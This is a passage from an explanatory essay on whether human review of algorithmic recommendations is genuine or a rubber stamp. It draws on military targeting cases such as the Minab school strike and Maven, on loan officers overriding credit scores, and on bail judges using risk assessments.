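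On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there. The Pentagon had not formally released the findings of its investigation by July, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and they were still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The available information about the cause comes from leaks and from experts describing how such strikes normally work.

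The reports agree that the Americans had outdated information. They had listed the site as military, but the school had since been walled off from the base next door. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

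Reports disagree about AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that this was a fixed target, probably from a list that analysts had built over decades, and that the mistake was human. They thought software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught it. In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg article, the review found old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline goes further than those findings. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated information, but it did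 not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

If that account is accurate, the reviewers accepted a bad recommendation and also assumed that the software was checking the intelligence, which its maker says was never its responsibility. An officer could then approve the target in good faith, believing it had already been verified. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision at Minab. He may be right, but we still wouldn't know whether that person had any information that could have led to a different decision.

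The number of strikes is not enough to establish whether review was possible. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 11 people working around the clock could finish in two days. Central Command surely had more than 11 people available for a war, but the number it assigned to review is not public.

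The US military was left with far fewer people whose job was to protect civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a program in 2022 to map where civilians are and analyse the risks before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). One person working for 48 hours without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate.

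These cuts were a policy choice, and they removed a human check without any proof that a machine could replace it. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The current version may be much better. But the figures measure only how well it recognises objects in images, and a version that scored 100% could still direct a missile at a school, because it would have correctly identified a building.

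The same gap appeared in the 2019 raid in Syria against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports a survivor's claim that he and two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge who was in it. The number of strikes Maven has aided since 2017 remains classified, so nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate.

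After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for problems that human reviewers missed. This could well have caught the Minab error, because a public business listing showed the school. But it also gives officers more reason to assume that the software has done the checking. Unlike the state legislators who responded to Cigna by insisting on review by a doctor, the military added a second machine check to back up the officer.

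### Two experiments on advice about targets

Experiments can show what a person would have decided without the software, which accounts from a war can't. The researchers know the right answer and record each participant's judgement before and after the software gives its advice.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), more than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike leaves behind. Participants then saw a quick series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot, physically present or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with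 their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire.

The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer in nearly 60% of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers only about half the time. Making the robot look more human had little effect.

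The participants gave up correct judgements for worthless advice. But they had little evidence to rely on, because they could not look at the marked image again. The finding therefore applies less to an analyst who can open the file than to an officer who, like B., had permission to approve a target without examining the intelligence.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a similar task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Some then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

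The study tested for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and for its opposite, an aversion to algorithms. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was hard and when the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. The findings about knowledge suggest that a short introduction to a targeting program could make officers more credulous than no introduction at all, although the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone.

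Neither experiment used a sample of serving officers, who might defer to a machine either less or more than the participants did. An officer has training, may face an inquiry, and knows that the people on the screen are real, all of which should encourage care. But an officer also has commanders demanding more targets, and may make the same decision dozens of times a day for weeks, which no participant did. The experiments are good evidence that people can defer to a machine on a question of life and death within minutes, without any pressure to hurry, but they don't measure how often trained officers do so.

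The experiments also leave out a central part of the Lavender case. B. and the other officers say the army no longer required them to form a judgement, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants formed one and then abandoned it. The officers knew about the 10% error rate, so better information about the machine would not have changed much. Deferring to a program that is right 90% of the time is also sensible for someone who would be right 70% of the time alone, while deferring to a robot that answers at random never is. Neither experiment addresses the better question about Lavender, which is whether an analyst with the file and an hour to read it would have caught many of the remaining errors.

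### The approval that remains

Israel and the United States both say that a person decides on every strike against people or buildings that software selects from intelligence, and no military has announced that it has dropped human approval for such strikes. Some weapons do fire without human approval, such as the guns that defend warships, but they target incoming missiles, and a human would be too slow. Ukrainian drone makers told Air Force Times that the risk of hitting the wrong target is still too high to let software make the final strike decision. One said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

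If the six officers are right, Israeli commanders decided to keep requiring officers to approve targets but to stop requiring them to examine the targets first. These officers were allowed to skip the examination, whereas the insurers' case managers faced discipline for departing from the software. The decision followed a check of the software's reliability, while nobody at Cigna seems to have measured anything. The check found that one selection in ten was wrong, and the army accepted those errors because it wanted more targets. With the same 90% accuracy, a different army, or the same one in a quieter year, could have kept its analysts examining the selections.

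American rules would leave room for a similar change. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, although most new autonomous weapons need the consent of senior officials before the military develops and fields them. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A law requiring an officer to approve every strike would not have changed what B. did, since he approved every time.

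## Loan officers and credit scores

Lending provides better evidence than insurance or war on whether reviewers stop judging, and whether their judgement was worth having. American banks have recorded their staff's disagreements with credit scores for decades, and bank supervisors have published formulas for counting them, whereas no outsider knows how often military officers reject the targets that software proposes. A lender also finds out, usually within two years, whether the people it lent to are repaying.

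### How a score becomes a decision

A *risk score* is a number or category that predicts how likely a person is to default on a loan, reoffend or miss a court date. A credit score is a risk score for borrowers. *Scoring and Modeling*, part of a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank supervisor, describes how to build one. A modeller takes a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. The modeller then looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones and assigns points to each. An applicant's score is the total of their points. The lender chooses a *cut-off*, lends to people who score at or above it, and refuses the rest.

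The cut-off reflects how much risk a bank will accept, and does not separate people who will repay from people who won't. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) is a bulletin to bankers and examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In its example, a score of 200 means 60 good accounts for every bad one. A bank with its cut-off at 200 would refuse people who scored 199, although nearly all of them would repay. If a loan officer lends to one of them anyway, the loan will almost certainly be repaid, so repayment is hardly evidence of the officer's good judgement.

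Officers make a *low-side override* when they approve someone below the cut-off score, and a *high-side override* when they refuse someone above it. The OCC calculates the low-side rate as the share of applicants below the cut-off who get a loan, and the high-side rate as the share of applicants above it who don't. A later OCC handbook for examiners, *Credit Card Lending*, has a sample tracking table in which approvals drop from 89% to 15% at a score of 650, presumably the cut-off.

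| | Score of 650 or more | Score below 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,050 | 72 |
| Refused | 110 | 500 |
| Override rate | 9.5% (high-side) | 12.6% (low-side) |

The handbook recommends judging low-side overrides by comparing loans just below the cut-off with loans just above it. An officer with good judgement picks the best of the applicants who narrowly failed, so their loans should do better than those of applicants who narrowly passed. In the sample table they do worse, with 8% going bad compared with 5%. The bank cannot run this test on the 110 people its officers refused above the cut-off, because they never received loans.

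A recorded override does not always mean that somebody exercised judgement. The OCC distinguishes *informational* overrides, where the officer knows something the score leaves out, from *intuitive* ones, which rest on a gut feeling. Banks also record *policy* overrides, which follow from management's rules for certain applications, and a clerk could apply those rules without forming an opinion about the borrower.

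According to the OCC's handbook, most large retail lenders use software to approve high scores and reject low ones without human review. Only borderline applications go to an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend. Some banks defined the borderline as a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, and did not count decisions within it as overrides. A bank that did this could report an override rate of zero while its staff decided every case in the band. The OCC called the practice inappropriate and told banks to treat the upper score as the cut-off.

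### Limits on disagreement

Bank supervisors have worried more about officers who disagree with the score too often than about officers who never do. In a 1997 bulletin, the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found. It told banks to set a maximum override rate, monitor it closely and phase out any overrides that had not proved effective. The FDIC tells its examiners that "a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score".

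One concern is that a bank that lends to applicants who score below its cutoff no longer knows what losses to expect. Another is discrimination. If an officer makes an exception for only one of two applicants with the same score, race or sex may have influenced the decision. OCC examiners could therefore compare the people who benefited from overrides with applicants from protected groups who had similar scores and were turned down.

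Neither the bulletin nor the FDIC's guidance on scoring and underwriting sets a maximum override rate. The OCC left the figure to each bank, noting that vendors of scoring models suggest a reasonable level in their manuals. It said the right level depends on the product and on whether the bank uses the score as an aid or as the decision itself. According to the handbook, banks generally limit both kinds of override. A low override rate may therefore mean only that an officer has used all the exceptions the bank allows.

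The OCC withdrew the 1997 bulletin in April 2026. Its replacement, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC says it will not criticize banks for departing from it. The change does not require banks to drop the limits they already have.

Bank supervisors sometimes treat a lack of disagreement as a warning. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, says that exceptions to lending policy should be rare where approval is automated, but it lists "extremely low or non-existent exception volumes" among the signs of possible trouble. The FDIC explains that the bank's policy may be so vague that nothing counts as an exception, but does not mention the possibility that officers have stopped reading the files.

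These caps resemble naviHealth's target for lengths of stay, since both discourage staff from disagreeing with a prediction. The caps are easier to defend because a bank can check them against loan repayment, which the officer doesn't control and which doesn't happen merely because a score predicted it. A bank that tracks its overrides can find out whether the cap is too tight, at least for the loans it made.

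### What officers add when they may disagree

In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced an automated underwriting system and ran it alongside its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships to one or the other, and some 140,000 of them became loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report in *Rise of the Machines* that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default than the human underwriters' loans. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher.

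The human underwriters actively competed with other lenders for each loan, and Jansen and colleagues think they cut prices to win. The lender restricted risky borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value, and the underwriters made many loans to these borrowers just under that limit. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than theirs. The underwriters also did worse relative to the machine on applications whose outcomes were hardest to predict, where one might have expected experience to matter most.

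This experiment supports formally removing human review, at least from the lender's point of view. But it compared people and the machine working separately, so it doesn't show whether a person reviewing the machine's decisions would have improved them.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 lenders, all suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used a platform that scored their customers and recommended how much credit to give each one. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommendation up or down. Departures from the recommendations grew by 18% more in this group than in the other, and suppliers with the slider raised credit lines by larger amounts than they cut them.

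Customers of suppliers with the slider went on to pay more reliably than the other group's, but only because of private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For every other kind of customer, suppliers without the slider did equally well. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider led them to take on worse credit risks and make more sales, a trade-off they may have wanted. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Still, it suggests that people help when they know something the model has no data on, as a supplier might after dealing with a tiny firm for years.

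Inside information may be only part of the explanation. *Second Opinions* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selects some borrowers for verification by a person. The human screeners charged higher interest rates than the algorithm had set for borrowers with identical credit profiles. Their increases also helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted. A higher rate can push a borrower into default, but the study attributes the result to better screening. If that is right, people can add something by reading the same information differently from the machine. The screeners may also have raised rates to protect themselves.

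These results do not mean that officers should disagree with the algorithm more often. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu says in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already very accurate and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The gains came from a small number of overrides where the algorithm's reasons did not fit together. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often, but they chose their cases better. They approved good borrowers who would otherwise have been refused, without approving many more bad ones. Lu gives no figures there, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

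The European Commission ran an experiment in which 1,411 professionals from hiring and banking made decisions with advice from an AI that was either fair or discriminatory. They followed the advice in about 55% of cases, so they weren't rubber-stamping it, but they followed it equally often whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. The discriminatory advice served as seeded errors, and on average the professionals were no better at detecting it than a reviewer who rejects files at random.

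One possible reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. A person who reads one woman's refused application may find the refusal reasonable, and only a comparison with similar male applicants would show a pattern. The OCC's examiners made such comparisons across many applicants. Even an attentive reviewer who decides one case at a time may be the wrong safeguard against this kind of error.

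### The lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a company in Zhejiang province, China, that lends to small businesses. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers alone judged applicants, based on their finances and what the officers could learn about their reputations. In 2021 the company handed every decision to an AI system. In mid-2023 it gave the final decision back to officers, with the AI advising them.

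This account contains no evidence that the officers had stopped judging before the company removed them in 2021. The company brought people back because Chinese regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, rather than because the software had deteriorated. The AI had been offsetting high risks with high rates. A lender that loses the whole loan on every default and has no other costs can break even with about 26% of borrowers defaulting if it charges 36% interest, but only about 19% if it charges 24%. A rate cap can therefore make a model too inaccurate to use even if the model hasn't changed. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of small businesses, for which figures alone were presumably less informative.

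The company recruited experienced people from other lenders rather than rehiring its old officers. This got around the loss of skills that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, but it depends on other lenders continuing to employ people who practise those skills.

Under the new arrangement, the AI examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns the application to an officer. The officer and the employee who handled the application talk to the applicant online for about 30 minutes. The officer then decides and writes down the reasons. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024. At half an hour each, those interviews would take about 400 hours, so officers also had time to interview many applicants they refused.

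The loan officers often departed from the AI's recommendations. In a sample of 18,490 approved loans, the AI had recommended refusing 60.9%. This figure is not an override rate, because privacy law kept the company from retaining rejected applications, so the number of AI refusals that the officers upheld is unknown. The company says the officers rarely refused a loan that the AI had approved. They also lent more than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), for longer (25 months against 17) and at lower rates (14.5% against 18.2%).

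#### Did the officers make money?

Chen and colleagues estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms and would have earned 12,109 under the AI's. The officers lowered the value of about 43% of the loans but gained more on the rest than they lost.

The estimate depends heavily on how much people would have borrowed under the AI's terms, since the officers' profits were higher mainly because they lent more. In the paper's worked example, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the credit line, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan under the AI's terms and 5,933 under the officer's. But the AI's credit line was large enough for the whole 100,000. If the borrower had drawn all of it at the AI's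 higher rate, the profit would have been 6,982 yuan, which is 1,049 more than under the officer's terms.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that people with larger credit lines borrow more. When they used the alternative assumption, their findings about what made officers useful became much weaker, though some still held. The company recovers the principal of nearly all its loans, partly by contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. So the study could not test whether the officers' generosity led to more unpaid loans. At a lender less able to collect, approving people whom the AI had refused might have been expensive.

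#### When they helped and when they did harm

The comparisons between officers' decisions are more informative than the average contribution, which was about 210 yuan per 100,000 borrowed. The table shows, in the same units, how much more or less an officer contributed in various circumstances.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The officer noted that family would support the borrower | 13% | +460 |
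| The officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| The officer's comment was among the longest quarter | 25% | +370 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| The officer noted the business's prospects | 14% | +220 |
| The borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| The officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −700 |
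| The application came through a remote region | 13% | −600 |
| The officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −480 |
| The officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −380 |
| The officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −230 |

Officers helped when conversations gave them information the AI did not have, for example that a borrower's daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. They did harm when they had a reason to be lenient. The company displayed every officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and those who had fallen behind made worse decisions. The result for officers and applicants with shared origins is fairly convincing because officers did not choose their applicants.

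Chen and colleagues attribute some of the other losses to officers' aversion to algorithms. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". Borrowers with several loans have complicated finances, and the AI handles complicated financial data well, so officers who adjusted its terms for these borrowers as freely as usual probably made the terms worse.

The finding about documents deserves more caution. An officer who asks for a bank statement that the AI has already processed may distrust the AI for no reason, but a conscientious reviewer would also ask for it. Officers may ask for documents mostly when an application already looks doubtful, in which case the request did not cause the loss. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other circumstances.

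In July 2024 the company began giving officers' default rates over the previous 12 months as much weight in their evaluations as the number of loans they approved. It had previously had no formal rule about loan quality. After the change, information about family support and business prospects became more valuable, and the harm from shared origins and remote applications was no longer detectable. But falling behind colleagues, fatigue and second-guessing the AI all did more damage than before. The change made officers care more about defaults, and some seem to have responded by trusting themselves too much.

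### Which lending has rubber stamps

"Rubber-stamping" poorly describes what loan officers do in the lending that researchers have studied. In credit cards and similar mass-market loans, an application with a clear score usually never reaches an officer. In the car-loan experiment, the underwriters had plenty of influence and used it badly. In trade credit and small-business lending, people often changed the machine's terms, and they did best when they knew the borrower or had talked to them. This evidence fits well with Züger and colleagues' idea that a reviewer is there for special cases.

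The description could still be accurate in places nobody has studied. Lenders that open their records to economists, or let them run experiments, are probably more interested than most in what their officers contribute. No bank in these studies published override rates for the borderline applications its software sends to people, and those are the decisions where nominal review would be easiest to miss. The question also matters legally in the EU, whose highest court held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

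Human review is probably most likely to be a rubber stamp for borderline credit card applications. The underwriter often has only the data that the model has already used, does not meet the applicant, and may work under a cap on exceptions. Following the score is then the safe choice, even for an underwriter who reads every file. A small-business loan officer who has half an hour to question the owner has more information, and the Zhejiang company also used a screen on the wall to urge its officers to approve more applications, whatever the AI recommended.

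## Bail judges and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. These often include *money bail*, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out and gets back by attending court and staying out of trouble. Many courts now give the judge a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The usual worry is that busy judges will rubber-stamp the software's suggestions.

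Evidence suggests that bail judges often override risk scores, even in decisions that take only minutes. Banks cap their loan officers' overrides, but courts generally can't require a judge to follow a score. It is harder to tell whether the overrides do any good.

### From a score to a recommendation

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how risk scores reached judges in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist, mostly about criminal history. The answers gave a score from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the score. The judge made the bail decision within a few minutes.

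A risk score only predicts how likely a defendant is to cause trouble. To turn it into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's legislature did so in June 2011, with a law recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. About 90% of defendants fell into those groups, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants on such terms. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

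A judge could therefore override the new recommendation without doubting the software. The judge might accept that a defendant was a moderate risk and still think a moderate risk was too high.

### How often judges disagree

Judges in Kentucky could easily override the recommendation to release a defendant without money bail. They had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", was enough. After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%. That is a large increase, but judges still overrode the recommendation more than half the time.

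The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports a 2018 study in which the law professor Megan Stevenson measured a 13-point rise in releases without money bail in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The officer B. described the opposite in Israel, where staff checked Lavender's choices at first and then came to rely on them.

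Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

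These override rates partly reflect defendants' finances, because the study classified cases by whether the defendant got out. If a judge set bail at several thousand dollars despite a recommendation to release, the case counted as following the recommendation if the defendant raised the money and as an override if not.

Judges also differ widely in ways that averages don't show. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where the tool recommended release. Some 15% of judges followed that advice less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The judges' age, previous occupation and area helped predict which group they fell into, but half of the variation remained unexplained. Which judge a defendant was assigned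 could matter more than the recommendation.

#### How much agreement is deference

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how often a judge would have agreed with the software without seeing its output. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated a widely used set of risk scores, the Public Safety Assessment, for every case. If the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation. Otherwise the judge decided without it. Case numbers were assigned in order of arrival, so the two groups of cases were alike apart from the printout.

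Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the software's recommendations in both groups. They matched about 70% of the time when the judge did not see the printout, and 5.6 points more often when the judge did. An auditor who saw only the second group would find the judge agreeing with the software in roughly three cases out of four, and might credit it with far more influence than it had. Among the 1,891 cases in the early data, the judge released 705 defendants in each group on a signed promise alone.

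The trial covers one county, and the judge might have agreed with the printouts more often after using them for many years. The longer records that exist show no such increase. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They cite work on sentencing in Virginia, where the recommendations lost influence over time, as they did in Kentucky.

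### Whether the overrides are any good

A judge's disagreement with a risk score is only useful if the judge is right often enough. This is hard to check in bail cases because nobody learns how a defendant kept in jail would have behaved if released, just as nobody learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which made the choice of judge close to random. Suppose a judge releases 83 defendants out of 100. The researchers asked how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those 83, so how they would have behaved is unknown. But other judges released more of the people with similar scores. The researchers tracked how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, and used this to estimate what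 would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released. Holding the number of releases fixed means that a judge does not look bad merely for being lenient.

By this measure, 10% of the judges beat the algorithm and 90% did worse. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

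The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after someone else who had been released before trial was arrested for a serious violent crime. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be among the better ones.

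A court could not easily use these results to let only its best judges override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably. The method also assumes that judges are trying to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. The law in this city allows them no other aim, and the results were similar for violent crime alone. But judges elsewhere may have other legitimate reasons to disagree.

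This study and the Dane County trial tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues kept each judge's release rate fixed and compared how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, including its cut-off for acceptable risk. Showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to accuracy, and following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A strict cut-off can lead to unnecessary bail even if the prediction behind it is good.

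The RAND study suggests that detaining more defendants often does little to reduce reoffending. Judges who followed release recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate, but defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among the judges who followed the recommendations more often.

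### How a recommendation shifts blame

Albright argues that a recommendation based on a defendant's risk level can change a judge's decision, even if the judge already knows that level, because it changes who gets blamed. A judge who releases someone without money bail may end up in the news if that person commits a crime, but is unlikely to be found out for jailing someone harmless, because a person in jail can't show that they would have behaved.

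Albright models this. Let m be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and B the blame the judge would then face. Let j be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and K the downside for the judge of jailing someone. The judge demands money bail when mB is greater than jK.

Suppose m is 20%, B is 10, j is 50% and K is 3. Then mB is 2 and jK is 1.5, so the judge demands money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release for defendants like this one. The judge can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong, so B falls to, say, 7. mB is then 1.4, which is below jK, so the judge releases the defendant without demanding money, even though the risk hasn't changed.

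Albright could test this in Kentucky because the state used the same checklist before and after its 2011 law. If recommendations only inform judges about risk, the law should not have affected judges who already heard the risk levels. If recommendations reduce blame, releases without money bail should have risen for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who got the recommendation, but not for high-risk defendants, who did not. Releases followed this second pattern in about 131,000 cases.

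The most informative comparison is between defendants with 13 points (moderate risk) and 14 points (high risk), who are almost equally risky. Before the law, those with 13 points were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because judges heard a different label. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the rate at which defendants with 14 points were released on those terms, which was 16%.

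The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some of this could still be due to the information in those levels. To estimate how many judges had been ignoring them, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. After the law, crossing that line made a difference of 9.9 points, only 2.0 points more than before. If the labels affected judges who had just started considering them as much as they affected the others, judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised releases without money by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

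As another check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges should be able to tell without software that these people are low-risk, but their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason, since nobody measured what the judges feared. Judges may instead have read the law as showing how lenient the legislature wanted them to be, and adjusted out of respect. Real cases do suggest that blame plays a part. Albright cites a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

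But blame can't fully explain the judges' decisions. A judge who ignores a recommendation to detain takes the biggest risk in Albright's model, yet judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of those recommendations. They worked under a law that directed them to release most defendants, which may also have protected them from blame.

If Albright is right, the recommendation is the liability sponge here, because some of the blame falls on it instead of the judge. This gives a reviewer a reason to agree with it even if they have read the file carefully and don't trust the software.

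### When the recommendation to release disappears

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain immigrants. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then changed it so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

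Officers could still release people, but they followed the tool's recommendations to detain at nearly the same rate as before, even though it now recommended detaining people whom the old version would have recommended releasing. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so Hausman's result can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. It seems unlikely, though, that the risk immigrants posed suddenly doubled.

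A falling override rate is evidence of declining review only if the software has stayed the same. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, officers using the same tool overrode nearly 22% of its decisions in the first year. The rate fell to 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. Because the rate measures how often officers disagree with the software, a change to the software can lower it even if officers review cases just as carefully. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, counts 19 versions of the algorithm in those years.

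### Kentucky takes the judge out

Kentucky eventually stopped asking judges to decide on release in many minor cases. Under a program called Administrative Release, a pretrial officer releases eligible defendants *on recognizance*, which means they pay nothing to get out and owe no bail money if they later miss court. The state began trying the program in a few counties in September 2013 and made it mandatory statewide in January 2017.

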